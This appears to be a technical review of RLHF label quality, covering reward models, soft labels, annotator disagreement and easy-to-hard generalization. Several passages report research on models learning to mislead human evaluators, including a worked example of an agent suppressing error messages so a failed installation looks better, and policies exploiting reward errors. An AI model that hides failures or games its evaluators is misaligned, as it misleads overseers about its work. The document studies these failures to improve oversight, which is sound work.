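In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the study's code and argued that its training setup was unrealistic. In the reading task, the reward models never received the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but could not check it. The policy received only the opening of the passage. By GPT-4o's assessment, 86% to 88% of these shortened passages lacked enough information to answer the question. If a policy cannot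 find the right answer, training can teach it little except how to be persuasive.

Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model. With roughly the original setup, the reward again rose while accuracy fell slightly. When they gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they withheld the full passage again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They didn't repeat the human study, rerun the task-specific version or retrain the programming model, although they found that about a third of the programming prompts were also cut short.

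Wen and colleagues replied that they left the information out deliberately, because human evaluators working under time limits also lack information. This fairly describes many annotators, but the paper presents the training as a standard pipeline, and a competent team would normally give a reward model the document in question. The critique therefore weakens the claim that ordinary RLHF makes models this misleading. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

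*Machine Bullshit* (2025) provides some more evidence in the same direction. It found that RLHF raised the share of responses with a perfect satisfaction rating to more than 80%, and also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). However, these are counts of misleading language, not error rates of human evaluators.

The "before" figures in the table matter most for checking labels because they don't depend on the disputed training. Evaluators who had passed a screening and earned more for being right misjudged 31% of the programs and over 40% of the reading answers.

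### When the evaluator sees only part of what happened

More time would have helped some of those evaluators. It doesn't help if the evidence never reaches the evaluator at all, which is the case that Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, analyse mathematically. In their model, the evaluator sees an observation, such as a log file, forms a belief about what probably happened, and judges by the average value of those possibilities. This average is the apparent value, and it can miss the true value in either direction:

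overestimation = max(0, apparent value − true value)

underestimation = max(0, true value − apparent value)

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two kinds of failure, each relative to a comparison policy. Neither definition requires intent to deceive. In *deceptive inflation*, a policy causes more overestimation on average while appearing at least as good. In *overjustification*, a policy reduces underestimation but also lowers true value. For example, an agent overjustifies when it prints a long, unwanted log to prove that an installation worked.

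They prove that if the policy with the highest apparent value is not truly the best, it must show at least one of these failures relative to the best policy. This follows because apparent value minus true value always equals overestimation minus underestimation. The trained policy has at least as much apparent value as the best policy and less true value, so this difference is larger for the trained policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same observation, and that the developer has unlimited comparisons and optimizes fully.

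This example adapts one of theirs, with some invented numbers. An agent may try to install a program, and the evaluator reads the log. The agent can add a command that suppresses error messages, so a log with no message could mean that the agent never tried or that it failed and hid the error. Not trying is worth 0 and a hidden failure is worth −6. The evaluator suspects that 10% of such logs come from hidden failures, so their apparent value is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × (−6) = −0.6.

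| What happened | Message in the log | True value | Apparent value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation worked | Success | 6 | 6 |
| Agent did not try | None | 0 | −0.6 |
| Installation failed, error shown | Error | −5 | −5 |
| Installation failed, error hidden | None | −6 | −0.6 |

Now the evaluator compares the two failures. The hidden one is worse but appears better by 4.4 points, so by the Bradley-Terry formula, the evaluator prefers it with probability sigmoid(4.4), or 98.8%. Five independent evaluators would all prefer it 94% of the time, so the wrong label would usually pass even a unanimity filter.

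Suppose the installation works 80% of the time. An agent that shows its errors has a true value of 0.8 × 6 − 0.2 × 5 = 3.8. An agent that hides them has a true value of 3.6 but an apparent value of 4.68, so training favors hiding. Training would stop favoring it only if the evaluator suspected a hidden failure behind more than 83% of the logs with no message.

One person who tried to open the program would discover the failure that five more people reading the same log would also miss. Lang and colleagues also study corrections based on a model of the evaluator's beliefs, but inspecting the result directly is simpler when someone can do it.

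### Spot-check the labels, topic by topic

Developers should check a random sample of confident labels against reference labels, separately for each topic. The sample should come from the pairs that remain after all the filtering, and whoever supplies the reference label should not see the original one. They also need evidence or time that the annotator lacked, for example to run the code, read the whole document or inspect the machine. A developer reading through a few examples is not enough, because developers can be misled in the same way as their evaluators, as Wen and colleagues point out.

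Reference sources make mistakes too, so another expert should review every mismatch before anyone counts it as an annotator's error. This review won't catch cases where the annotator and the reference source made the same mistake.

Checking by topic matters because a low average error rate can hide a topic with many errors. If nine equally large topics have an error rate of 1% and another has 30%, the overall rate is only 3.9%. Label accuracy varied this much in the PADMÉ pairs, even within customer service. Before filtering, the label matched the human majority on 90% of the friendliness pairs but only 62% of the clarity pairs.

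A reasonable default is to keep a topic in the confident set only if the check shows that its error rate is below 5%. If n labels are checked and the true error rate is 5%, the chance of finding no errors is 0.95^n. This falls below 5% at n = 59, so 59 checks without an error are enough to pass a topic. But this test is harsh on good topics, because a single mistake fails them. Larger samples can allow a few errors and still give a topic with a 5% error rate less than a 5% chance of passing:

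| Labels checked | Most errors allowed | Chance of passing if 1% are wrong | Chance of passing if 2% are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% | 30% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% | 55% |
| 208 | 5 | 98% | 76% |

With 208 checks per topic, ten topics need at most 2,080 reference labels. The total will be lower if some topics have many errors, since the checker can stop on a topic at the sixth error.

The 5% limit is a judgement, and no experiment described here establishes it. Such a limit could depend on how many confident pairs have a wrong answer that looks better to a hurried reader. If 100 of 1,000 pairs are misleading in this way, and annotators make all their mistakes on them, getting 60 right and 40 wrong, then the rule "the answer is correct" contradicts 40 labels and the rule "the answer looks correct" contradicts 60. The correct rule therefore fits the labels better. The two rules fit equally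 well at 50 mistakes, which is 5% of the 1,000 pairs, and beyond that "the answer looks correct" fits better. With only 20 misleading pairs, the rules would fit equally well at 10 mistakes, or 1%.

The check should therefore also record which answer looks better to someone with a minute and no tools. A topic should leave the confident set if its labels are wrong on at least half of the pairs where the worse answer looks better, even if it passes the overall test. For example, five errors in 208 labels are acceptable overall. But if the worse answer looked better in only six of those pairs, and all five errors were among them, the labels mostly train the reward model to prefer whichever answer looks better. Six pairs are too few for a firm estimate, so a team that wants to keep the topic should first find and check more such pairs. A stricter overall limit makes sense where a mistake could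 injure someone, and showing that the error rate is below 1% takes 299 checks without an error.

If a topic fails the check, its pairs should count as hard cases, and the audit table should show the new coverage gap. A pass applies only to outputs like those in the sample. In Wen and colleagues' study, the same pool of evaluators approved far more wrong answers after the policy changed, so the check needs repeating whenever annotators start labeling outputs from a newly trained policy.

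## Decide whether to train on pairs that people were unsure about

Even when the confident labels pass their checks, a developer still has to decide what to do with the pairs on which annotators were unsure or disagreed. The developer can drop them, as Meta did for Llama 3, or label each pair with the majority's choice, so that a 3–2 vote counts the same as a 5–0 vote. Other options are to record the split, or to train the reward model to predict both a score for each response and how widely people's opinions of it will vary. The best choice depends on why people were unsure, but few experiments have taken those reasons into account.

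### One 60–40 pair under two kinds of label

A soft label records the share of annotators who chose a response. If p is the share who preferred response a, and d is the reward model's score for a minus its score for b, the loss is:

loss = −p × log sigmoid(d) − (1 − p) × log sigmoid(−d)

This is the ordinary loss when p = 1 and the loss for a tie when p = 0.5. For values of p in between, the loss is lowest when the predicted probability equals p, the share of votes, which happens at d = log(p / (1 − p)).

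Suppose three of five annotators prefer a. The majority label is a hard label, with p = 1, while the soft label has p = 0.6:

| Lead of a over b (d) | Predicted probability that a person prefers a | Loss, hard label | Loss, soft label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| 0.405 | 60% | 0.511 | 0.673 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.127 | 0.927 |
| 4 | 98% | 0.018 | 1.618 |

Under the hard label, a larger lead always lowers the loss, as it would for a unanimous pair. Under the soft label, the loss is lowest at a lead of 0.405, so training reduces any larger lead. Entering the five votes as five separate pairs has the same effect, because their average loss equals the soft-label loss.

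When the majority is wrong, a soft label reduces the damage but doesn't remove it. In the earlier example of 100 hard pairs, the wrong answer looks better in 50. Suppose annotators vote 60–40 for whichever answer looks better, and both candidate rules put 4 points between the answers. On those 50 pairs, the looks-correct rule has the lower loss. Its advantage per pair is:

advantage = (2p − 1) × lead

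This comes to 4 with majority labels and 0.8 with soft labels, so soft labels remove 80% of the pull towards the wrong rule. Dropping the pairs or labelling them as ties removes all of it, but a false tie also trains the model to ignore a real flaw.

### An experiment with four levels of agreement

In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) tested how people's agreement on the training pairs affects a reward model. They started from 64,832 human judgements, each a choice between two summaries of a Reddit post, and kept only pairs that several people had judged. People split 11 to 11 on one pair, about a road trip, while all 22 people who judged another pair rejected a summary that ended "Help me please."

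They used these to build four training sets of 2,000 pairs: the pairs with the highest agreement, the pairs with the lowest, a spread that followed the range of agreement in the original data, and a random draw. They trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model on each set and tested it on 1,267 other randomly chosen pairs. The spread set gave the highest accuracy and the fastest improvement, and the lowest-agreement set was clearly the worst.

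They also compared the reward models' scores with expert ratings of news summaries. The table shows rank correlations for the most accurate version of each model, where 1 means the same ranking and 0 means no relation:

| Training set | Coherence | Factual consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest agreement | −0.13 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| Highest agreement | 0.35 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.51 |
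| Spread | 0.54 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.74 |
| Random | 0.47 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

The spread set did better than the highest-agreement set on relevance (0.74 against 0.51) but much worse on factual consistency (0.35 against 0.75), so anyone worried about invented facts would prefer the highest-agreement set. But much of these differences may be due to chance. Gooding and Mansoor note that the random set had nearly the same mix of agreement levels as the spread set, yet the two sets differ by 0.34 on factual consistency.

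When the researchers used the reward models to train a small summarizer, the spread set again gave the best results and the lowest-agreement set gave the worst, measured by word overlap with reference summaries. With the highest-agreement set, two of the three overlap measures did not improve. Gooding and Mansoor suspect that clear-cut pairs mostly teach superficial signs of quality. They suggest generating such pairs automatically and saving annotators' time for subtler ones.

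The experiment is good evidence against training on contested pairs alone. It is weaker evidence about whether to drop them, because all four sets were the same size, whereas a developer who drops pairs ends up with less data. The test labels also came from the same kind of annotators as the training labels, so a reward model would have lost no accuracy by missing the same things they missed.

### When the model finds a pair difficult

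The best-known case for dropping difficult pairs comes from Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, whose subtitle warns of "the hidden risks of difficult examples". They worked with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO uses the Bradley-Terry loss, with this score for each response:

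score = β × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model)

Here β is a constant that the developer sets. To measure difficulty, the researchers split the data in half at random, trained a model on each half and recorded its loss on each pair in the other half. They did this three times and averaged each pair's losses. Models trained on different samples learned the pairs in much the same order, so the measure reflects more than chance variation in a single run.

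They then trained on only the easier half of UltraFeedback. The benchmark was AlpacaEval 2, on which a language model compares answers to 805 prompts with those of a reference model:

| Starting model | Win rate, all pairs | Win rate, easier half | Length-adjusted, all pairs | Length-adjusted, easier half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 12.5% | 28.9% | 15.1% | 27.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 15.5% | 25.3% | 18.2% | 24.9% |

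These are the paper's headline gains of 9 to 16 percentage points. Part of the improvement comes from longer answers, which Gao and colleagues acknowledge their method tends to favour. Adjusted for length, the gains are about 7 and 12 points.

The researchers tested whether the difficult pairs lowered performance because their labels were wrong. They flipped the labels of the most difficult 40% of pairs in a smaller data set, and performance still dropped when training reached those pairs. They concluded that label errors were not the main cause. But flipping helps only if more than half of the labels are wrong. If 30% were wrong, flipping would leave 70% wrong, so the test cannot exclude a serious minority of errors. The researchers also tried a soft label of 0.6 on every pair, which treats each label as 60% likely to be right. This changed the win rates by less than a point, perhaps because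 it weakened good and bad labels alike.

One proposed explanation for why leaving out difficult pairs can help is that they exceed the model's capacity. In a test with three sizes of one model family, the best share of the data to keep rose from 64% for the 3-billion-parameter model to 81% for the 14-billion-parameter one. Using a share that works for one model may therefore discard pairs that would be useful for a larger one.

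Difficulty for a model is different from human doubt, since a small model may struggle with a pair that any programmer could judge at a glance. GPT-4 supplied the UltraFeedback labels, so the main experiment had no human annotators who could be unsure. Like the model-based filters described earlier, a difficulty filter can also drop a correctly labelled pair because the model has learned the wrong rule.

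Qi, Xu and Jin (2025) did nearly the opposite in *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* and also reported success. They scored the pairs with an existing DPO model and trained only on the 10% with the smallest score gap between chosen and rejected answers, which are the pairs with the highest loss under that model. When trained on pairs from SHP, a data set of human preferences, their reward model scored 70.6% on the RewardBench test set, compared with 70.1% using all the data and 68.8% using a random tenth. With a Skywork data set, accuracy on difficult chat questions rose from 68.9% to 77.9%, but accuracy on reasoning fell from 83.5% to 61.4%.

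A small gap can arise because both answers are good or because both are poor. *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compares these cases by dividing UltraFeedback into thirds: prompts whose answers varied a lot in quality, prompts whose answers were similar and good, and prompts whose answers were similar and poor. A Llama-3-8B model trained with SimPO, a relative of DPO, won 25.2% of AlpacaEval comparisons after training on the similar, good answers, 5.2% after training on the similar, poor ones, 4.2% with the varied ones and 17.5% with all the data. On a data set with human labels, the differences were under one point, so the size of the effect may not carry over.

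A closer test of human doubt used the confidence that annotators reported in the MultiPref data. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, removed the pairs that annotators were least confident about before training with DPO. The win rate on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 39.5% to 38.7%, but the length-adjusted win rate rose from 35.6% to 36.1%. On Arena-Hard, a set of more demanding user questions, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 45.2%. These effects are small and mixed, and much smaller than the gains Gao and colleagues got by filtering pairs according to how difficult they were for the model.

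None of these experiments tested reward models on answers that nobody could judge. The benchmarks used ordinary user requests, or comparisons that somebody could label, so a reward model that relied on appearance for answers nobody could judge might have scored just as well. Tasks with an answer key are more informative because they allow a direct comparison between noisy labels on hard problems and clean labels on easy ones.

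### Why annotators disagree

The researchers behind *Diverging Preferences* read samples of contested pairs from MultiPref and HelpSteer2 and looked for the causes. A pair could have several:

| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and amount of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, for example in poems | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

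The researchers concluded that most disagreement reflects what individuals want, not mistakes by annotators. That counts against a general policy of dropping contested pairs or treating the minority view as noise. But up to a quarter of the contested pairs involved an error that annotators had missed or weighed differently. The true share may be higher, since the count excludes flaws the researchers also missed.

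They then checked whether reward models can detect contested pairs. One model, trained on averaged ratings from HelpSteer2, scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 0.86 apart when they agreed on a tie. The gap was 1.22 on contested pairs, about halfway between those figures. On pairs where annotators strongly preferred opposite answers, it was 1.34, closer to the figure for a clear winner.

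Training on every annotator's label did not make the reward gap between two responses a reliable sign of disagreement. The researchers measured how often a pair that people disagreed about had a smaller gap than a pair they agreed on. For the Bradley-Terry models trained on all labels, this happened 44% of the time on MultiPref and 49% on HelpSteer2, while guessing would give 50%. So although soft labels work as intended on the training pairs, a small gap on a new pair is no evidence that people would disagree about it.

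### Predicting how much opinions will vary

A single score for each response cannot show whether everyone was nearly indifferent between two responses or people were divided into two camps. *Diverging Preferences* therefore gives each response a bell curve of scores, with a mean and a spread. The difference between two responses' scores also follows a bell curve. A difference within 0.5 points counts as a tie, one of 0.5 to 1.5 as a slight preference, and anything larger as a strong preference.

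Suppose response a leads by 0.5 points on average. The predicted votes then depend on the spread of the difference (its standard deviation):

| Spread | Strongly a | Slightly a | Tie | Slightly b | Strongly b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1% | 49% | 49% | 1% | 0% |
| 2 | 31% | 19% | 19% | 15% | 16% |

Training adjusts the means and spreads to match the votes. On MultiPref, the resulting model ranked a contested pair as more contested than one people agreed on 61.5% of the time, and it predicted preferences about as accurately as an ordinary reward model (66.4% against 66.3%). This is an improvement, but the model is still weak at detecting disagreement.

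Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, point out a difficulty with learning the spread from pairs alone. When annotators only pick a winner, the bell-curve model gives:

P(a preferred to b) = Φ((mean(a) − mean(b)) / √(spread(a)² + spread(b)²))

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a leads by 1 point and both spreads are 1, the probability is 76%. It is also 76% if a leads by 10 points and both spreads are 10, so we can't distinguish the two cases from such votes, however many we collect.

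Their remedy is to also ask whether individual responses clear a low bar and whether they clear a high one. The two bars (the "anchors") give two equations for each response's two unknowns, its mean and its spread. Suppose the bars are at −1 and 1. If 84% of people would put a response above the low bar and 16% above the high one, its mean is 0 and its spread is 1. If the shares are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the spread is 2.

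For their experiments, Fang and colleagues got the anchor labels from a separate reward model or from a language model acting as judge. The table gives the accuracy of reward models with 3 billion parameters on two test sets, RewardBench and PPE-P:

| Training method | MultiPref, RewardBench | MultiPref, PPE-P | HelpSteer3, RewardBench | HelpSteer3, PPE-P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 75.9% | 57.1% | 77.7% | 60.3% |
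| Soft labels | 71.7% | 59.3% | 79.4% | 60.9% |
| Mean and spread, no anchors | 73.2% | 57.7% | 78.7% | 60.3% |
| Mean and spread, anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80.4% | 58.2% | 83.8% | 61.4% |

Soft labels did modestly better than majority labels in three of the four columns and clearly worse in the fourth. The anchored model did best in three columns, but it was the only method with access to the anchor labels, so some of its advantage may come from DeepSeek rather than from modelling the spread.

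The researchers also trained a small policy with each reward model from MultiPref and scored the results with a larger reward model. With majority labels, or with a spread but no anchors, quality soon fell as the policy exploited errors in the reward. They report no rapid fall for soft labels, and the anchored models stayed stable throughout.

A spread learned from votes measures disagreement between people, so it won't reveal an error that everyone missed.

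### Estimating which annotators to trust

Some doubt comes from annotators who are careless or out of their depth. Cao, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *RE-PO*, estimate how reliable each annotator is while the policy trains. If m is the model's current probability that the labelled winner is better, and q is the annotator's estimated reliability, the probability that the label is right is:

w = m × q / (m × q + (1 − m) × (1 − q))

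The method uses w as a soft label and sets each annotator's reliability to the average w of their labels. On MultiPref, it gave a Llama-3-8B model a 44.4% win rate on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 39.3% for DPO.

The method's weakness is that it uses the model's own predictions to estimate whether a label is correct. Suppose a model has learned to score answers by their appearance and gives a wrong answer a 4-point lead. An expert with an estimated reliability of 90% labels the other answer as better. The model gives that label a probability of 1.8%, so w is 14%, and training treats the correct label as probably wrong. Fixing the expert's reliability at 99% would raise w to 64%. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail if the starting model is badly misaligned.

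Huang and colleagues estimate reliability from the votes alone, before training. For each possible true answer (a, b or a tie), their method estimates how often each annotator votes for a, b or a tie. It alternates between inferring the true answers from the votes and updating these rates until they stabilize. The method then drops pairs whose inferred answer is a tie from the training set. On MultiPref, the share of ties rose from 12% under simple voting to 29%, so the method removes a substantial part of the data.

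The remaining pairs get more weight if reliable annotators agreed on them. With equally reliable annotators, a unanimous pair gets a weight of 0.88 and a 3–2 pair gets 0.51. The full method had a win rate of 40.7% on AlpacaEval 2 and 46.6% on Arena-Hard, against 39.5% and 43.7% for DPO. The estimated answers accounted for most of the gain. The weights alone did slightly worse than DPO (39.0% and 42.5%).

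This calculation treats annotators' mistakes as independent once the true answer is fixed. If four people miss the same error and an expert catches it, the method will probably infer that the four were right. If that happens often, it will also mark the expert as unreliable. Reliability estimates therefore help when some annotators click carelessly, but they do little to correct mistakes that most annotators share.

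### A rule for each reason for doubt

Whether and how to train on a pair should depend on why people were unsure about it. The annotation form can collect much of this information with separate buttons for "about equally good", "depends on the user" and "cannot tell". The table is a judgement based on the evidence above, and no experiment has tested it as a whole.

| Reason for doubt | How to recognize it | What to do with the pair |
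|---|---|---|
| The answers are about equally good | Someone with enough time and the right tools also finds no important difference | Label it as a tie |
| People want different things | Annotators agree on the facts but give different reasons, such as length or tone | Use the vote shares as a soft label; predict a spread too if the system must notice divisive answers |
| Some annotators were careless | The disagreement follows particular people across many pairs | Collect new votes or weight by reliability, with the experts' reliability fixed in advance |
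| One answer is better, but annotators cannot tell which | They click "cannot tell", or an expert finds a serious error that most of them missed | Leave it out until a reference label is available, and count it in the coverage gap |

Discussion can help separate differences in taste from missed errors. Gooding and Mansoor report that the researchers who collected the summary data agreed on only about 65% of the hardest comparisons, but on about 95% after discussing them. This suggests that much of the disagreement was not a lasting difference in taste. People can also talk each other into the same mistake, though, so an expert should check some of the pairs they settle.

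Many existing data sets record how people voted but not why. For these, an expert can take a random sample of each topic's contested pairs and, as in the earlier check for confident labels, pick out those where the clearly worse answer looks better to a hurried reader. Soft labels would favour the rule that agrees with most of the votes on these pairs. Suppose the expert finds 20 such pairs with five votes each. If 55 of the 100 votes went to the worse answer, soft labels would favour the looks-correct rule, and the topic's contested pairs should stay out of training. If only 30 did, soft labels would favour the correctness rule, and the pairs can stay in.

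## Measure accuracy on tasks harder than the training set

The choices described so far leave many hard cases out of training, so a developer has to test how the reward model scores them. Testing on held-out pairs that passed the same selection filter can make the model look much better than it is.

Suppose a reward model picks the better answer in 90% of easy pairs and 62% of hard ones. In the invented audit table above, the filters kept 650 of 1,000 easy medical pairs and 40 of 1,000 hard ones. On a test set drawn from these survivors, the model would score:

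(650 × 90% + 40 × 62%) / 690 = 88%

If half of the cases in real use are hard, the reward model's overall accuracy there is 0.5 × 90% + 0.5 × 62% = 76%. The test score would probably be higher than 88%, since the 40 hard pairs left in the test set are likely to be the easiest ones. A larger test set of the same kind would reduce the random error in the score but would not bring it closer to the accuracy in real use.

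### The procedure

1. Choose a measure of difficulty and a cut-off before training anything.
2. Train a reward model only on pairs below the cut-off.
3. Test it on pairs above the cut-off, using reference labels.
4. Train a second reward model on the same number of pairs from the whole range of difficulty, and test it on the same hard pairs.

The fourth step requires some correctly labelled hard pairs for training, but without it, nobody can tell whether a reward model scored 62% because its training set lacked such pairs or because the test pairs are too hard for any reward model of that size.

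Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, put the comparison into one number. It also uses the accuracy of a model with no training on the task, and it measures every accuracy on the hard test set:

share of gap recovered = (easy-trained − untrained) / (hard-trained − untrained)

If the untrained model scores 55%, the model trained on easy data 62% and the comparison model 70%, easy training recovers 7 of the 15 points that the comparison model gains, or 47%. The comparison model in their formula trains only on hard data, but a model trained on all the data can replace it. The ratio becomes unstable when the comparison model barely beats the untrained one, so the three accuracies should always appear beside it.

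### How many hard pairs, and how good the labels must be

The number of test pairs for a 95% confidence interval of a given half-width is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / (half-width)²

With p = 0.62, an interval of five points either way requires about 362 pairs, and ten points either way requires about 91.

When two reward models are tested on the same pairs, a difference in accuracy is easier to detect than their separate confidence intervals suggest, because the only pairs that matter are those where one model is right and the other is wrong. Suppose the comparison model gets 253 of the 362 pairs right (70%) and the easy-trained model gets 224 (62%). If only the comparison model was right on 60 pairs and only the easy-trained model was right on 31, a split that uneven would happen by chance less than once in 200 tries.

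Reference labels also contain errors. If they are right with probability q, and their errors have nothing to do with the reward model's, then:

observed agreement = accuracy × q + (1 − accuracy) × (1 − q)

accuracy = (observed agreement + q − 1) / (2q − 1)

With q = 0.8 and an observed agreement of 60%, the accuracy is 0.4 / 0.6, or 67%. The correction widens the confidence interval by a factor of 1 / 0.6, so an interval of ±5 points takes about 1,025 pairs instead of 362.

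Independence of errors is a strong assumption, because a tired expert and a reward model can both pick the same polished wrong answer. If the labels' errors all fell on pairs that the reward model also got wrong, an agreement of 60% would mean an accuracy of only 40%. If they all fell on pairs that it got right, the accuracy would be 80%. A team that doesn't know where its model falls in this range should pay for more accurate reference labels before it pays for a larger number of them.

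### Choosing a measure of difficulty

Hase and colleagues measured difficulty in seven ways. Six describe difficulty for people: school grade, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, the length of the question, the length of the answer and the number of reasoning steps. The seventh depends on how badly other language models predict the answer. For grade-school science, they counted questions for grades 3 to 5 as easy and those for grade 8 as hard. For arithmetic word problems, they counted problems with two or three steps as easy and those with six to eleven as hard. Accuracy fell with difficulty on every measure, but the measures were only weakly correlated with each other.

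Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, argue that human measures are the wrong ones for studying language models. They collected the results of thousands of models on six benchmarks and estimated each question's difficulty with a formula from educational testing:

P(model answers correctly) = sigmoid(ability − difficulty)

This has the same form as the Bradley-Terry model, with the question and the model being tested as the two competitors. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated only weakly with most human measures of difficulty. The number of reasoning steps, for instance, had a correlation of 0.49 with estimated difficulty on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another.

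When a reward model is trained on confident labels, how hard tasks are for humans determines which labels are missing, and how hard they are for the network affects how well it performs without those labels. A reasonable default is to set the difficulty cut-off by an expert's estimate of how long a proper check would take, as in the audit, and to record the policy's success rate wherever an answer key exists.

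*Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) has a test design worth copying. The researchers had a model attempt each mathematics problem 32 times, and called a problem "hard" if the model succeeded less than 20% of the time and "hardest" if it never succeeded. They also removed test problems that closely resembled a training problem, which would otherwise let a verifier score well from memory. That left about 150 test problems in each group, enough to estimate an accuracy of 62% to within about eight points.

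### The case for optimism in 2024

Hase and colleagues mostly tested Llama-2-70B, then a leading open model. They used three methods: putting ten or fewer solved examples in the prompt, training a simple classifier on the model's internal states, and lightly fine-tuning the model on 160 examples. Prompting with easy examples recovered between 70% and 100% of the gap.

They also found that if a hard label cost twice as much as an easy one, spending the same budget on easy labels usually gave higher accuracy on hard questions. They then assumed that hard labels are wrong twice as often as easy ones. On high-school and college science questions, easy labels gave higher accuracy once 10% of them and 20% of the hard ones were wrong. This supports leaving out hard pairs with poor labels, though the advantage depends on how poor those labels are.

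The benefit shrank as the difference in difficulty grew. On college science questions, eighth-grade examples recovered 74% of the gap and third-grade examples 57%.

These tests measured question answering and did not use a reward model. The researchers think that so few examples mainly drew out knowledge the model already had. The result may not apply to a reward model trained on tens of thousands of pairs, which has many more chances to learn a rule such as "the answer looks correct".

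Kordi and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. They sorted each benchmark into ten groups by difficulty, fine-tuned a model on one group at a time and tested it on the rest. Fine-tuning helped most on groups of similar difficulty and less as the difficulty gap grew, and in some cases the model did worse than before fine-tuning. Some groups held only about 76 questions, so individual results are noisy, but the pattern recurred across seven models from two families. They present this as a challenge to Hase and colleagues and to *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*. It bears more directly on Hase and colleagues' work, because *Easy-to-Hard Generalization* claims that models that judge answers generalize better than models that produce them.

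### A reward model trained on levels 1 to 3

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* used problems from MATH, a collection of competition problems graded from level 1 to level 5. The reward models learned from solutions to problems at levels 1 to 3, mostly with a label on each step, and people supplied no labels for levels 4 and 5. In weak-to-strong generalization, by contrast, a weaker supervisor labels the hard tasks, but unreliably.

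In the first experiment, the reward model chose among many solutions by weighted voting, which adds up the scores of the solutions that reach each final answer and picks the answer with the highest total. In one level-5 problem, a robot takes 2.5 hours to travel a kilometre and 90 seconds to cross a hallway of unknown length. The most common answer was 36 metres, which comes from mixing up hours and seconds. The 139 solutions that gave this answer had a total score of 11.3. The 99 solutions that gave the correct answer, 10 metres, had a total score of 23.7, so weighted voting picked 10 metres.

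A 34-billion-parameter policy and its reward model solved 52.5% of the 500 test problems using 1,024 solutions per problem. Policies of that size trained on easy problems solved at most 46.0% using plain majority voting over 256 solutions. Weighted voting helped more on hard problems than on easy ones. It helped most in algebra and precalculus and least in counting and probability, which is a good reason to report results by topic.

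The researchers ran a similar test on programming problems. They trained a reward model only on introductory problems and had it pick the best of 16 programs:

| Size of policy and reward model | Problems | One random program works | Program chosen from 16 works | At least one of 16 works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | Interview (300) | 2.7% | 5.0% | 9.3% |
| 7 billion parameters | Competition (100) | 0% | 3.0% | 6.0% |
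| 34 billion parameters | Interview (300) | 3.3% | 10.7% | 18.3% |
| 34 billion parameters | Competition (100) | 0% | 3.0% | 8.0% |

These results are good evidence that a reward model can be useful on problems harder than those it was trained on. They don't show how much it lost by not training on hard problems, because the reranking experiments omit step 4 of the procedure and include only reward models trained on easy problems.

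### Where the gain from reinforcement learning came from

The researchers then used the reward model to train 7-billion-parameter policies. The best of these solved 34.0% of the test problems, compared with 33.0% for the best earlier result with labels from all five levels. That is a difference of five problems in 500.

The published percentages imply that the test had 238 easy problems and 262 hard ones, so they can be turned into counts. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Iterative DPO repeats direct preference optimization on fresh pairs of solutions. PRM800K and MetaMath are the two sources of training solutions:

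| Training run | PRM800K: easy solved (of 238) | PRM800K: hard solved (of 262) | MetaMath: easy solved (of 238) | MetaMath: hard solved (of 262) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 67 | 32 | 105 | 39 |
| PPO, easy questions, answer key only | 100 | 37 | 121 | 40 |
| PPO, all questions, reward model, key for easy questions | 108 | 39 | 128 | 42 |
| PPO, all questions, key for all, no reward model | 100 | 28 | 121 | 35 |
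| Iterative DPO, easy questions, reward model and key | 100 | 32 | 128 | 42 |
| Iterative DPO, all questions, reward model, key for easy questions | not reported | not reported | 118 | 28 |
| Iterative DPO, all questions, reward model, key for all | 91 | 30 | 114 | 32 |

With PPO and the reward model, accuracy on hard problems rose from 12.2% to 14.9% (seven more problems) in one case and from 14.9% to 16.0% (three more) in the other. Easy problems accounted for 41 of the 48 additional solutions in the first case and 23 of the 26 in the second. PPO with both the reward model and the hard questions solved two more hard problems in each case than PPO with only easy questions and an answer key.

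Gains this small could be chance. A net gain of seven would be fairly convincing if it came from seven new solutions and no losses, but not if it came from 20 new solutions and 13 losses. The paper's fine-tuning results give a sense of the noise. With the PRM800K solutions, a policy fine-tuned on easy problems solved 32 of the hard test problems, one fine-tuned on hard problems solved 34, and one fine-tuned on everything solved only 26.

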